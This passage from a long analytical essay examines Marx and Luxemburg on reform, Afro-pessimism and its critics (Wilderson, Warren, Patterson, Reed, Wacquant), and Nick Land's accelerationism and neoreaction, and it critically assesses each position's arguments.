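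By the time of *Capital*, Marx saw the apparently fatal contradiction as only a riddle from the French economist François Quesnay, who wondered why people interested solely in exchange value keep lowering the exchange value of their goods. They do so because they care about the surplus, which grows as goods get cheaper, as the table of the working day shows. Heinrich traces Marx's earlier mistake to the world economic crisis of 1857–58. Marx was writing during the crisis and expected it to bring revolution, but it soon ended and capitalism came out of it stronger. *Marx against Marx* similarly regards the *Fragment* as out of step with the main current of Marx's thought.

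Heinrich seems right that a shrinking share of direct labour does not in itself threaten capitalism. But if paid labour almost disappeared, the effect on profit would be a serious problem for anyone who still holds the labour theory of value.

### The working day

Marx campaigned for legal limits on capitalism, which he would have had no reason to do if he had wanted it to go faster regardless of the consequences. In 1864 he called the Ten Hours' Bill "the victory of a principle". Two years later he drafted instructions for the Geneva congress of the First International, an association of workers' organisations from several countries. In them he described a limit on the working day as a precondition for every further step towards emancipation and proposed eight hours. In *Economic Manuscripts of 1861-63* he describes a struggle for a normal working day that ends with the state imposing a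 law on capital.

An accelerationist could argue that even a legal limit of eight hours speeds up mechanisation, because it rules out the second case in the table, where the employer lengthens the day, and so gives employers a stronger reason to try the third. Marx remarks on the "giant strides" that the factory system made once the working day was shorter. But he wanted the limit because he thought workers needed it for their health, and for the time to learn, meet and organise, since he expected them to emancipate themselves. That expectation can be criticised on several grounds, including Wilderson's objection that a theory built around the exploited worker cannot account for the slave. It still sets Marx apart from Land, who gives people no such role.

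### Bernstein and Luxemburg on reform

A law could shorten the working day. At the end of the 1890s, the German Social Democrats, the leading Marxist party of the time, quarrelled over whether enough such laws could replace a revolution.

Eduard Bernstein, a friend of Engels, argued in *The Preconditions of Socialism* (1899) that Marx's predictions were failing. He said that the middle class had not disappeared, the number of property owners was growing, and credit and cartels were making crises milder. He wanted socialists to stop waiting for capitalism to collapse and work through parliament, trade unions and cooperatives. He had already written that he cared only about the socialist movement, not its final goal.

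Rosa Luxemburg answered Eduard Bernstein in *Social Reform or Revolution* (1899). She argued that credit makes crises worse because it lets producers expand far beyond what they can sell. Trade unions can defend wages, but she compared this work to the labour of Sisyphus because it never ends. She also argued that a legislature could abolish serfdom because it was a legal status, whereas workers enter factories because they own nothing to live on, so parliament cannot free them by repealing a law. Luxemburg concluded that people who choose reform instead of taking power have chosen a different goal, not a slower way to reach the same one.

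Luxemburg did not reject reforms, however. For her party, she wrote, "the struggle for reforms is its means; the social revolution, its aim". She thought workers learn to act together by fighting for shorter hours and the vote. A Marxist student who says that capitalism cannot be reformed is taking Luxemburg's side in this dispute, and can support a better labour law for the same reasons she gave.

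The argument from law has a gap, since a parliament could in principle change who owns the factories, even if it cannot end poverty by repealing a law. Luxemburg doubted that the owners would allow this. Bernstein was right that no final collapse was near, though Luxemburg's view of credit looked much better after 1929. The parliamentary welfare states of the twentieth century delivered much of what Bernstein hoped for, but they left most people working for a wage, as Luxemburg had said reforms would.

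## Afro-pessimism: the argument, its critics and the question of nihilism

Luxemburg held that no series of labour laws would end wage labour. Frank Wilderson, who teaches drama and African American studies at the University of California, Irvine, turns the same point against Marxists. In *Afropessimism*, Wilderson (2020) writes that no Marxist revolutionary would say shorter hours and higher wages fix what is wrong with capitalism. In his view, neither civil rights laws nor a workers' revolution would fix the position of Black people.

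"Afro-pessimism" once referred to pessimism about Africa. *Some Sociological Notes* (2023), by the sociologist Loïc Wacquant in New Left Review, recounts that the French minister Michel Aurillac used the term in a 1987 *Le Monde* article, warning readers not to conclude that development and democracy in sub-Saharan Africa had stalled for good. *The Flatness of Blackness* (Okoth, 2020) recalls that for decades the word described the relentlessly negative coverage of Africa in Western news media. The Hampton Institute points out that this pessimism gave the International Monetary Fund and foreign charities a reason to step in, because it implied that Africans could not solve their own problems. In the 2010s, American scholars adopted the word for a theory about slavery and the modern world that has almost nothing to do with African economies.

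### Patterson, Hartman and Fanon

In *Slavery and Social Death* (1982), the Harvard sociologist Orlando Patterson compared slaveholding societies from ancient Greece to the American South. He defined slavery as "the permanent, violent domination of natally alienated and generally dishonored persons". The domination is violent because masters must continually use force to enslave free people and keep them enslaved. Natal alienation means that the slave has no recognised claim on parents, children or ancestors. Slaves had families and loved them, but a master could sell a child away from its mother and owed her no explanation. Dishonour means that the slave has no standing of her own that other people must respect. Patterson calls this condition social death.

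Work is not part of this definition. Byzantine and Chinese emperors trusted palace eunuchs with great power, but Patterson still counts the eunuchs as slaves because everything they had depended on their master and respectable society shunned them.

Saidiya Hartman, a literary scholar, added the idea of fungibility in *Scenes of Subjection* (1997). A thing is fungible if another of its kind can replace it, as one bushel of wheat can replace another. Slaveholders traded people this way, and Hartman argues that even sympathisers used slaves as vessels for their own feelings. One of her examples is John Rankin, a white opponent of slavery who tried to feel what slaves suffered by imagining a master whipping him and his family. Rankin meant well, but he replaced the slaves in the scene with himself and his family. Hartman also writes of an "afterlife of slavery", and n+1's *Fire in the Hold*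 summarises her view as the claim that emancipation never truly arrived. In her own account, the afterlife includes measurable harms such as earlier deaths, worse schooling and more imprisonment.

Frantz Fanon, a psychiatrist from Martinique who later joined the Algerian revolution, wrote in *Black Skin, White Masks* (1952) that he found himself "an object in the midst of other objects". Wilderson uses the passage as an epigraph. Fanon also wrote that ontology, the philosophical study of being, does not allow us to understand the being of the Black man. Vaziri remarks in *Black Execration* that people often quote this sentence without explaining it well. Roughly, Fanon thought that being a person depends on others seeing one as a person, and that white society refused to see Black people that way.

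### Wilderson's argument

Wilderson introduces his theory with a story from 1988, when he was a museum guard in Minneapolis and his closest friend at work was Sameer, a photographer from Ramallah. Sameer told him that being searched by Israeli soldiers at checkpoints was even more humiliating when the soldier was an Ethiopian Jew. Until then Wilderson had thought of himself and Sameer as oppressed people with comparable grievances. He came to believe that Palestinians and Israelis, even while killing each other, held the same view of Black people.

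Across the essay "Gramsci's Black Marx" (2003) and the books *Red, White & Black* (2010) and *Afropessimism*, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. What makes someone a slave is social death, not forced labour.
2. Black people have remained socially dead since emancipation, whatever the law says.
3. Civil society defines a human being as someone who is not a slave, so it needs Black people to stay in that position.
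4. Reform works within civil society and cannot abolish something civil society needs.
5. Therefore only the end of that whole order would free Black people.

Civil society here means the press, universities, churches, unions and other organised public life outside the state. "Human" names a position in that society rather than a biological species, and Wilderson does not deny that Black people think and suffer. In *Red, White & Black* he describes Blackness as a "structural position of non-communicability", a phrase his ally Jared Sexton discusses in *Ante-Anti-Blackness*. He means that people in that position can speak, but people in the other positions cannot understand their words as a claim on themselves.

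The conclusion follows only if civil society could never define the human differently. Otherwise, a long enough series of reforms might change what civil society needs.

### The slave and the worker

Antonio Gramsci, the Italian communist, argued that capitalists in the West rule largely by consent. Schools, newspapers and churches persuade workers to accept the system, so a workers' movement has to win people over in those institutions. "Gramsci's Black Marx" objects that nobody ever sought the slave's consent. Wilderson illustrates this with a slaughterhouse. A Marxist sees exploited workers there and wants them to run the plant. But the plant accumulates and kills the cows rather than exploiting them, and it would presumably go on doing so under democratic management.

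Wilderson thinks violence against Black people also differs from violence against workers or Native Americans. Soldiers shoot workers because they strike, and settlers killed Native Americans because they wanted land, but he calls violence against Black people gratuitous because it needs no such reason. He quotes Patterson's remark that a worker who loses one job is still a worker and can find another, whereas masters had to keep repeating the original act of enslavement. He therefore argues that Marxists who treat the slave as a worker without wages are wrong to propose control of production as the remedy, because the slave's condition was never about production.

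Other Black radicals have linked slavery to the economy. *Stethoscope to the World* contrasts Wilderson with Cedric Robinson, who held that slavery and the slave trade "were integral to the modern world economy". Wacquant disputes the idea that violence against slaves was gratuitous. He argues that punishing one slave in front of the others terrified them into working, which is horrific but intelligible. He also points out that Patterson, Wilderson's main authority, attributes the constant violence partly to slaves' low motivation to work.

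This objection weakens the claim that the violence has no reason, and Wilderson's contrast with the striking worker depends on that claim. It does not refute the definition, since a reason for whipping slaves is not an account of what a slave is.

### Whether slavery outlived emancipation

Patterson denies that Black Americans are still socially dead. In a 2018 Harvard Gazette interview, *Harvard professor reflects on the Kerner Report 50 years on*, he calls it ironic that Afro-pessimists draw so heavily on his book, because he is not a pessimist. A society that inflicts social death refuses to recognise the slave as a member of the civic community. Patterson thinks the United States clearly recognises Black people as members, in politics, in culture and especially in the military. He agrees with the Afro-pessimists that segregation persists in private life.

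His three elements mostly support him. American law now gives Black parents the same claim to their children as other parents have, so natal alienation no longer exists as a legal condition. Violence is harder to judge. *Antiblackness of the Social and the Human*, which defends the concept, argues that masters did not have to break up slave families all the time, because "Constant terror does not require constant violation." A defender could say the same about a Black driver who gets home safely from a traffic stop but knew throughout that he might not. That is a good reason to think danger can shape a life even when no harm follows, but many people have lived in fear of the police without being slaves.

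Wilderson would say that Patterson is looking at historical changes within a paradigm, while the paradigm itself has stayed the same. He calls emancipation, the civil rights movement and the election of a Black president "merely changes in the weather". Sexton likewise says the theory raises to another level of abstraction what other Black scholars had left implicit. Wacquant objects that the theory is so abstract that no historical fact can bear on it. His objection is fair unless Wilderson can say what a change of paradigm would look like, and the only one Wilderson describes is the end of the world.

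Annie Olaloku-Teriba argued in *Historical Materialism* in 2018 that "anti-blackness" explains little once theorists detach it from the histories that gave "Black" its changing meanings. According to UCHRI's *Out of History*, Afro-pessimists treat slavery more as an origin story than as historical context. Wacquant gives some of the missing history, pointing out that South Carolina and Louisiana recognised groups between Black and white until the mid-nineteenth century. He also cites the sociologist Ellis Monk, who finds that on a range of outcomes, including income, health and imprisonment, the gap between light-skinned and dark-skinned Black Americans is wider than the gap between Black and white Americans. An Afro-pessimist can answer that people in the same position may fare very differently, but the position explains less the more their outcomes differ.

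The political scientist Adolph Reed Jr. objects on class grounds. In *Afropessimism, or Black Studies as a Class Project*, he argues that racism is an abstract idea and therefore cannot cause anything. Treating it as a cause makes the poverty of Black Americans today look like a continuation of slavery. Reed surely overstates the claim that racism cannot cause anything, since a belief can make an employer throw away an application. But the same disparity can have different causes in different periods. A sharecropper in 1900 might be poor because his landlord controlled his debts, and his great-grandson because the car plant closed. Cedric Johnson, whom the Hampton Institute groups with Reed as a left-wing critic of antiracism, similarly argues that American police exist mostly to manage the poor.

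Reed also charges, in his title, that the theory serves the academics who teach it. Wacquant agrees, and asks what use it would be to a Black janitor or accountant. Even if they are right about whom the theory serves, it could still be true.

### Whether humanity needs the slave

Wilderson's boldest claim is that everyone else needs Black people to remain slaves. He argues that other people assure themselves they are human by knowing they are not Black. He therefore regards anti-Black violence as a sort of therapy that keeps everyone else psychologically stable, rather than as a lapse from modern society's ideals.

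Much of Wilderson's evidence is anecdotal. Two months after the 11 September 2001 attacks, he shared an airport van with a white couple and a Pakistani driver. They were all cheerfully denouncing the Patriot Act, the new surveillance law, when the driver said he didn't know why he had brought his family to America. "Me neither," Wilderson replied, thinking of his own family, and the van fell silent. He concludes that the coalition could accept an immigrant's grievance but not a slave's. The driver could also easily have misunderstood the remark to mean that Wilderson didn't know why the driver had come either.

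*Against Afro-Pessimism*, a 2022 article in the American socialist magazine Jacobin, opens with a story that supports the opposite conclusion. Cori Bush, a Black congresswoman from Missouri, honoured the Palestinian American activist Bassem Masri in the House of Representatives. Masri had joined the protests in Ferguson after a police officer killed Michael Brown, a Black teenager. "Bassem was one of us," Bush said. If Sameer's remark counts as evidence about what humanity needs, Masri's conduct does too, though neither can settle the question.

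Wacquant accepts that Wilderson's claim that other people need Black people in order to feel human might, with qualifications, apply to societies as racially divided as the United States and South Africa. He doubts that it applies to the 1.5 billion people of China.

Okoth objects that Afro-pessimism erases African politics. Wilderson writes that no Black time precedes the time of the slave. He means Blackness as a category, not the people who lived in Africa, but the claim still leaves very little to say about Africans who overthrew colonial governments and tried to build socialist ones. Okoth tries to recover that revolutionary tradition in *Red Africa* (2023), and Prashad and Erskog have since extended the book's analysis. Fanon also belongs to this tradition. He ended *The Wretched of the Earth* (1961) by calling on his comrades to create a new kind of human being, which he would hardly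 have done if he thought the category of the human was beyond saving.

The philosopher Lewis Gordon, whose earlier work on anti-Black racism resembles the Afro-pessimists', objects that racists have tried to build an anti-Black world but have never completed it. He argues that calling Black people socially dead means considering only how their enemies see them and ignoring how they see one another. Wacquant makes a similar point using Patterson's 1967 study of Jamaican plantations, where slaves formed communities with their own values. Gordon also thinks that optimists and pessimists make the same mistake of wanting to know how a struggle will turn out before they join it.

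Fred Moten, a poet and theorist, accepts much of Wilderson's diagnosis but starts from escape instead of capture, writing of "fugitive movement" and "stolen life". For Moten, the life Black people make together, for instance in music, comes before the order meant to contain it, so "social death" describes that order better than it describes them.

Sexton (2011), in *The Social Life of Social Death*, replies that the two views are compatible, because Afro-pessimists never denied that Black people have a shared life. They claim only that this life goes on outside anything the state and civil society recognise. "A living death is as much a death as it is a living," he writes. Sexton has also complained that critics mistake the theory for a low opinion of Black people's abilities, when it is about the system that associates Blackness with lack. This is a reasonable answer to anyone who thinks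 Afro-pessimists regard Black people as helpless, but a weaker one to Gordon, who can still ask why civil society's failure to recognise that life should determine what Black people are.

### "The end of the world"

The phrase "the end of the world" comes from the Martinican poet Aimé Césaire, whose *Notebook of a Return to the Native Land* (1939) calls it the only thing worth beginning. Fanon quotes the passage, and Wilderson takes the phrase from Fanon. The "world" here is the order in which some people count as human because others do not, so its end need not involve anyone's extinction.

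Wilderson says that social death "can be destroyed" because people constructed it, as they did class and gender. In his view, Black people must first accept that they occupy this position, and then "burn the ship or the plantation, in its past and present incarnations". Language like this is probably the source of the Afro-pessimist kritik that Bodnick prints, which leaps from the claim that society is rotten to talk of burning.

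How literally Wilderson means this is unclear, and Wacquant cannot tell either. In *The Prison Slave as Hegemony's Silent Scandal*, Wilderson (2003) describes "an endless antagonism that cannot be satisfied (via reform or reparation)" and says that people must nonetheless pursue it to the death. Years later, at a workshop in Copenhagen, he sounded much milder. He asked the activists there to use the space created by their campaigns against police brutality and racist immigration rules to discuss problems that have no coherent solution. He did not tell them to give up those campaigns.

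A student could therefore accept the whole theory and still campaign for a police oversight board, expecting it to save some lives without ending anti-Blackness. Luxemburg supported reforms on similar terms, but she also expected workers to learn from them how to make a revolution. Wilderson doesn't describe how such a campaign could lead to the end of the world. Wacquant calls the result political abdication, and finds it ironic that the theory attracted Black graduates just as Black Lives Matter was filling the streets. Some Black people outside universities share the despair. When Wilderson summarised the Patriot Act for some Black residents of a retirement home in Oakland, a woman of eighty shook her head and said of white voters, "They go back to the polls like it matters."

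Wilderson also calls Afro-pessimism "a looter's creed: critique without redemption". In his account, slaves can long for everything to collapse "without being burdened by a vision of a new world". Crosby defined political nihilism as a call for destruction with no positive message, and by that definition Wilderson comes close to calling his own theory nihilist. Clarke (2023), in *Politics after Slavery*, reads the theory more generously, treating "world-abolition" as a negative prescription and relating it to the Frankfurt philosopher Theodor Adorno's view that "in wrong life there is no right life". On this reading, someone can know that an arrangement is wrong and refuse it without being able to describe the right one.

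Wilderson is not a moral nihilist, because he condemns social death as an injustice. It is less clear whether he would rule out any means of fighting it. He writes that a slave who raped the woman who owned him did a moral wrong that nobody can condone. But he adds that it would be a mistake to call the act a problem of ethics as well, since she kept her power over him throughout. The first claim sets a limit, but it is unclear how much the second weakens it.

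### Calvin Warren's Black nihilism

Calvin Warren accepts the label of nihilism, which most radicals accused of it reject. In the early 1990s, the philosopher Cornel West had used "nihilism" to describe a loss of hope, meaning and love among poor Black Americans. He compared it to a disease and wanted to treat it with love and political organising. In *Black Nihilism and the Politics of Hope* (2015), Warren calls Black nihilism "a necessary philosophical posture" rather than a pathology.

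The essay opens with arithmetic. The Declaration of Independence said that all men are created equal, yet American law counted a slave as three-fifths of a man. Black people hoped that the constitutional amendments passed after the Civil War would correct the sum. Warren thinks they were disappointed and that politics keeps renewing the same hope. His argument seems to be this:

1. Politics promises that Black suffering will lessen over time if people take part.
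2. The political order depends on that suffering, so it can never keep the promise.
3. People who go on hoping give their effort and loyalty to the order that harms them.
4. The ethical response is therefore to stop hoping for anything from politics.

Black citizens are often told that they must vote because others died for the right. Warren's nihilist would hear this as a demand that the dead keep serving the system that killed them.

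Warren calls the proper response "political apostasy". This differs from Russian nihilism, because an apostate leaves the church without necessarily wanting to destroy it. Nor is it moral nihilism, since he recommends it as the ethical course. He may not have given up on hope altogether. Political Theology Network's *A Spirituality of Liberation and the Destruction of Hope* reports his view that the political order has contaminated hope as a spiritual idea, which suggests that he thinks hope once had value.

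Warren's nihilism is closest to Nietzsche's account of the highest values losing their value. For Warren, that value is "the human". His book *Ontological Terror* (2018) argues that all humanism has depended on treating Black people as nothing. According to Emory University's description, he urges readers to take the human off its pedestal and look for other ways to exist.

Warren's argument depends mostly on the claim that politics can never deliver what it promises. But the grandchildren of freed slaves could marry legally and keep their children, and politics, along with the Civil War, had much to do with that. Warren can reply that other suffering replaced the old, but he would then need to show that it was just as bad or that the gains had some other cause.

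It is also unclear what apostasy is for. If withdrawing from politics would make Black people suffer less, Warren is offering a hope of his own. If it would not, he is asking people to refuse for the sake of integrity, and someone who might have gained health insurance from the next election would lose that chance. Of the Afro-pessimists, he comes nearest to rejecting every available means, though the direct harm is small, as it is with any non-voter. *Not Nothing* (Prevot, 2023) returns to West's essay in the light of Afro-pessimism and argues that divine love can defeat nihilism, an answer that works only for readers who believe in divine love.

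### Stopping production

None of these writers advocates speeding up capitalism or technology. In "Gramsci's Black Marx", Wilderson says the worker wants production to be fair and democratic, whereas the slave wants it to stop. Moten writes about escaping the system, and Warren about ceasing to believe in it.

Worsening anti-Black violence to hasten the end of this world would make no sense on Wilderson's premises. He thinks the violence renews the order of human beings, so more of it would strengthen the world he wants to end. One could still look for an accelerationist argument in how the artist Aria Dean, who has written elsewhere about what she calls "Blacceleration", introduces Wilderson and Dean's *Frank B. Wilderson III* (2020), her interview with him. She describes anti-Blackness as the antagonism that the world was built on and "will eventually be destroyed by". From this, someone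 might reason that it had better get worse quickly, much as Marx reasoned about free trade.

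## Nick Land's accelerationism

Marx supported free trade because he thought it would bring the revolution sooner. In *Anti-Oedipus* (1972), written after the failure of the French uprising of May 1968, the philosopher Gilles Deleuze and the psychoanalyst Félix Guattari considered a similar strategy for anti-capitalists on a much larger scale. The economist Samir Amin was advising poor countries to withdraw from the world market, and Deleuze and Guattari compared this advice to fascist economic policy. In a passage that Land reprints, they asked whether the revolutionary path might instead lead "still further" into the movement of the market, and they borrowed a phrase from Nietzsche in proposing to "accelerate the process". Nietzsche had been writing about the levelling of Europeans into a uniform mass, not about markets.

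The process Deleuze and Guattari have in mind is deterritorialization, the loosening of fixed social codes, roles and places. A village weaver's son might once have inherited his father's trade, parish and landlord. Factory work frees him from all three but leaves him with only his labour to sell. Deleuze and Guattari thought that capitalism then ties people down again, which they called reterritorialization. The factory worker now has rent to pay, a family to support and a nation to fight for. The philosopher Vincent Lê, in *A Conversation with Nick Land (Part 2)*, quotes their summary: "everything returns or recurs: states, nations, families." Their proposal to accelerate is also tentative. It consists mostly of questions, and its main claim begins with "perhaps".

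Jean-François Lyotard was less cautious in *Libidinal Economy* (1974), where he claimed that the English poor who went into the mines and factories had enjoyed the destruction of their bodies, villages and old identities. He expected readers to spit on him for this. Urbanomic's *Terminator vs Avatar*, an extract from an essay by the critic Mark Fisher, recounts that the book lost Lyotard many Marxist friends and that he later called it his "evil book". His claim is a fair objection to the idea that workers longed to return to the village, but it is a poor argument for giving people more of what they endured, since people can find some pleasure in what they cannot avoid.

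### Warwick and the word "accelerationism"

Nick Land, born in 1962, taught philosophy at the University of Warwick from 1987. In 1995 he and his colleague Sadie Plant founded the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit, whose members and associates included Fisher and the musician Kode9. They drew on French philosophy, the *Terminator* films, cyberpunk novels and jungle music, and used a lot of amphetamine. According to *The Faith of Nick Land*, a 2025 Compact profile based on an interview, they expected digital networks to dissolve hierarchies and even individual identity. Land told a journalist in 1995 that "a really big upheaval" was coming in 1996.

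Land left Warwick in 1998, had a breakdown and later moved to Shanghai. In *The No-Human Future*, Lê argues that Land's positions changed but his motive stayed the same: he wanted to undermine the human belief that the universe revolves around us. Around 1988 Land thought an insurrection against capitalism would do this best. By 1993 he had decided that capitalism would do it better, because its technology might produce an intelligence greater than ours.

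Land did not call this accelerationism. Benjamin Noys introduced the word in *The Persistence of the Negative* (2010) to criticise French theorists who wanted "to radicalise capitalism itself: the worse the better". Noys, Fisher and others discussed it at a symposium at Goldsmiths in London in September 2010, but Noys explicitly connected it with Land only in *Malign Velocities* (2014). Xenogothic's *Nowhere Fast* (2023) recalls that the bloggers who first debated the term were puzzled by how capitalism could keep speeding up while culture and wages stood still. The 2014 anthology *#Accelerate*, as quoted by Monoskop, says the word originally named "a certain nihilistic alignment" of philosophy with the excesses of capitalist culture. The connection with nihilism is therefore older than the quarrel over school debate.

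### The thermostat and the runaway loop

Land's 2017 essay explains capitalism using the concept of feedback from cybernetics, the study of systems that regulate themselves. In negative feedback, a change triggers a response that reduces it. A thermostat works this way, turning the heating on when the room is too cold and off when it is too warm. In positive feedback, a change causes a bigger change in the same direction. When a microphone is too close to its loudspeaker, it picks up a faint hum, the amplifier makes the hum louder, and the microphone picks up the louder hum, which is amplified again.

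Land thinks commerce and industry amplify each other, like a microphone and a loudspeaker in a feedback loop. Suppose extra trade worth 100 in one year leads manufacturers to install new machines, and the machines' output supports extra trade worth 120 the next year. If every round multiplies the extra trade by 1.2, it passes 600 after ten rounds. Now suppose a government diverts a quarter of each round's proceeds to something that adds nothing to trade. The multiplier falls to 0.9, and the extra trade shrinks towards zero.

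| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 5 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat halving an error of 4 degrees | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0.13 | 0.004 |
| Extra trade, multiplier 1.2 | 100 | 120 | 144 | 249 | 619 |
| Extra trade, a quarter diverted | 100 | 90 | 81 | 59 | 35 |

The bottom row also helps explain Land's politics. He complains to Lê that governments treat capitalism as a goose that lays golden eggs, spending the wealth it produces on other projects instead of reinvesting it in "the capitalist machine".

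The model's weakness is that nothing guarantees a multiplier above one. The howl from a loudspeaker stops getting louder when the amplifier reaches full power, and an economy can likewise run short of customers, cheap energy or new ideas. Land's essay contains no figures to show whether the multiplier exceeds one.

In a 2018 article, Lê argued that capitalism holds technology back in the long run, because capitalists defend their profits by cutting research, equipment and staff, and that it will therefore not produce the superintelligence Land expects. In another article, *The Decline of Politics in the Name of Science?* (Le, 2018), he concluded that politics is still needed to free science from its servitude to capital. For now, the money that profit-seeking companies have since put into AI counts against his prediction about technology.

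Lê has moved much closer to Land. He now tells Land that capitalism is a necessary condition of any goal-directed intelligence, because anyone pursuing a goal has reason to keep improving the means, and competition shows which improvements work. By this definition, even a hermit sharpening his axe is something of a capitalist. Capitalism becomes inescapable, but the definition is now too broad to explain much about shareholders or factories. Land agrees with much of Lê's argument but asks "where did it all go wrong?", because for most of history people kept capitalism from getting started.

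### How the loop puts an end to critique

The 2017 essay moves very quickly, and its main steps are easier to assess in a list:

1. Commerce and industry make each other grow in a runaway loop.
2. The loop serves nothing outside itself.
3. Humans are its temporary host and do not control it.
4. It breaks up institutions and beliefs more thoroughly than any critic or revolutionary could.
5. So "the process is not to be critiqued", and the only way forward is further in.

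Marx would have accepted something close to the second step. In *Capital* he mocks "accumulation for accumulation's sake", and he sees it as a reason to put production under human control. Land doesn't draw that conclusion, even though a process with no purpose of its own can still serve people's purposes. For example, diabetics get insulin even if the company that makes it cares only about profit.

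Land supports the third step by arguing that deliberation is slow and events keep getting faster, so by the time people agree that they must do something, it is too late. He imagines accelerationism answering them with a laugh. His argument describes some recent technology uncomfortably well, but it shows only that institutions are often late. People have sometimes caught up with a process that had outrun them, as Parliament did when it limited the working day decades after the first mills opened.

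The fourth and fifth steps explain why Land thinks he is completing critique. If critique means dissolving what people mistake for natural and permanent, then a market that empties villages and bankrupts old firms does more critique than any philosopher. Land writes in his 1993 essay "Machinic Desire," quoted in Lyddon's *notes towards an accelerationist theology*, that "only proto-capitalism has ever been critiqued," meaning that capitalism has already changed by the time a critic has described it.

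Fisher admired Land's seriousness. In a passage reproduced in This Cage Is Worms' *Mark Fisher on Nick Land* (2013), he contrasts academic Marxists, who give papers about antagonism and then go "off to the pub", with Land, who thought that a theory should change the person who holds it.

But Land has changed what "critique" means. For Marx and Horkheimer, critique explains how a social order works and whom it harms, in order to judge it. A market can show which institutions are weak, but not which deserve to survive. If it closes both a fraudulent bank and a good hospital, someone still has to say that the hospital's closure was a loss, and Land's fifth step rules out that judgment. His argument therefore ends the kind of critique that Marx had tried to make more radical.

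Land also protects his claim that only capital accelerates by making it true by definition. He writes that anything able to keep feeding acceleration "will necessarily, or by essence, be capital". A publicly owned laboratory that out-invented every private rival would therefore count as capital too. A critic in Triple Ampersand (2025) accuses Land more generally of making his position immune to reasons.

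### What Land leaves out of Deleuze and Guattari

Deleuze and Guattari thought that capitalism both sets people loose and ties them down, but Land credits it only with setting them loose. As Lyddon explains, Land attributes the tying down, or reterritorialization, to politics, which he sees as a futile attempt to hold capital back. In his k-punk blog post *Post-Apocalypse Now*, Fisher describes the result as Lyotard and Deleuze and Guattari "remixed to remove all traces of anti-capitalism".

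When Lê asks about this, Land replies that the two Frenchmen have "absolutely zero authority" for him and that their dislike of capitalism is France's problem. He is under no obligation to agree with them, but his reply doesn't settle whether they were right.

Fisher regarded Land's omission as a mistake because capitalism looks endlessly innovative while much of life under it stays the same or goes backwards. His example was a country with both iPhones and food banks. Companies also restrict people for their own reasons. A firm that patents a drug or locks customers into its software is protecting its profits, and it often asks the state for help. If companies want some of these restrictions, removing politics will not end them. Land could blame the state for granting the patent, but he would still have to explain why the firm wanted it.

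Land has since conceded some of this. He tells Lê that every society tries to contain capitalism, and that containment is "the other side of the story". He also asks whether this brings him back to reterritorialization.

### Agency and unconditional accelerationism

In a 2010 talk, Ray Brassier, who studied at Warwick and co-edited Land's collected writings, raised what is probably the most damaging objection to Land's accelerationism. Someone has to act to accelerate the process, but Land wants the process to dissolve the human agent, so the more the strategy succeeds, the less of that agent remains to carry it out. The advice to speed up is also of little use to people who control nothing.

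Land's answer is theological. Calvinists believed that God had already settled who would be saved, yet they still urged people to live well. He thinks they never reconciled these two positions but were right to keep both. Lê offers a simpler picture, in which politics cannot take the train off the track but can speed it up or slow it down, and Land says Lê has got it "exactly right".

This seems to concede that people have some control. If politics can change the speed, they can ask which speed is better for them. Delaying the outcome by a century would matter to everyone who lived in that century. Land's premises describe the outcome, but they give no reason to want it sooner.

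Some younger writers dropped the recommendation to accelerate. In his 2017 essay, Land praises them as "unconditional" accelerationists, neither left nor right. One of them, Vincent Garton, called the position "antipraxis". On this view, no programme can steer the process, whether it comes from socialists who want to take over the machines or from reactionaries who want to put a chief executive in charge. People may act as they like but should not expect to direct history. The position avoids Brassier's objection because it no longer asks anyone to accelerate anything, but that also means it is hardly accelerationism in the usual sense. It resembles a fatalism about technology that a pessimistic opponent of technology could share.

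### Hyperstition

In "Machinic Desire", Land describes the history of capitalism as "an invasion from the future by an artificial intelligent space". The idea comes more or less from *The Terminator*, in which a future machine sends agents back in time to secure its own existence. Land calls such ideas hyperstition, which Compact reports he defined as "fictions that make themselves real".

Fiction can help bring about what it describes through ordinary causes. A teenager might read a novel about thinking machines, grow up to run an investment fund and pay engineers to build one. Many market beliefs also help make themselves true, because a company that everyone expects to succeed can borrow more easily. In these cases the cause comes before the effect. Land makes the much stranger claim that the fiction reached us from the future it describes. The investor example doesn't require that claim,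 and Land has not offered a case that does.

Land's predictions have a mixed record. The upheaval predicted for 1996 never came. His colleagues had similar hopes for the millennium bug, a fault that many people feared would crash computers on 1 January 2000, but it didn't bring the upheaval either. In "Meltdown", an essay of the mid-1990s, however, he preferred neural networks that learn for themselves to AI that follows rules written by programmers, and today's large language models are neural networks. Some computer scientists already held the same view. The essay also contains his best-known sentence, "Nothing human makes it out of the near-future", which d'Ancona quotes in *Nick Land, the dark magus of AI*.

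### Neoreaction, democracy and race

In 1992 Land called politics "the last great sentimental indulgence of mankind", a line quoted by Torpedo the Ark. Twenty years later he wrote almost entirely about politics. Compact attributes the change to disappointment that the cyber-revolution never came. The dotcom crash came instead, followed by Facebook, which tied people to their offline names and faces. Land decided that progressives were holding capitalism back. He took the term "the Cathedral" from Curtis Yarvin, who blogged as Mencius Moldbug. Yarvin used it for universities, the media, charities and the civil service, which he believed rule Western countries without admitting it.

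Land named the movement in his essay *The Dark Enlightenment* (2012), which, according to Non Copyriot's *Locating the Alt-Right*, rejects the Enlightenment's democratic and humanist values. He opposes democracy because, he argues, politicians win elections by spending wealth now, so voters gradually consume what capitalism would have reinvested. He tells Lê that libertarians understood this but had no way to get anyone to listen. Yarvin's solution was to turn the state into a company with a chief executive and tradeable shares. Residents would have no vote, but they could leave, and competition for residents would force the company to govern well.

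Leaving is harder for a pensioner whose family lives nearby than for a programmer with savings. The owners of a state could also close the border if too many people left, and no resident could stop them. Democracy's economic record is also better than the argument suggests. Large language models came mostly from American companies, in a country the Cathedral had supposedly controlled for decades. Land now admits that the neoreactionaries' despair about capitalism was "a bit overstated".

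Land's views on race are part of this politics. In a 2014 essay he predicted that successful people would keep marrying one another until they formed a genetically separate elite, and he called the prospect "hyper-racism". The New Centre for Research & Practice, where he taught online, dropped him in 2017 over tweets about Muslims and immigrants. The magazine Spike accuses him of "rampant antisemitism". He told Monica Sobchak in the interview *In conversation with Nick Land, the ‘father of accelerationism’* that he is a "demographic-reconstruction alarmist because I like liberalism". He means that liberal societies depend on trust and shared habits, which large-scale immigration can weaken.

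In the conversation with Lê, Land goes further and says that the Chinese are "congenitally disposed" to contain capitalism. His own account of history undermines this claim. He says China suppressed capitalism under Mao and let it loose under Deng Xiaoping, a change that took only a few years, too fast to be genetic. He also says capitalism began in northern Italy because rival city-states could not agree to restrain it, which explains its origin through politics and geography rather than ancestry. It is also odd that he worries about which humans serve as hosts, since he regards humanity as a whole as a temporary host.

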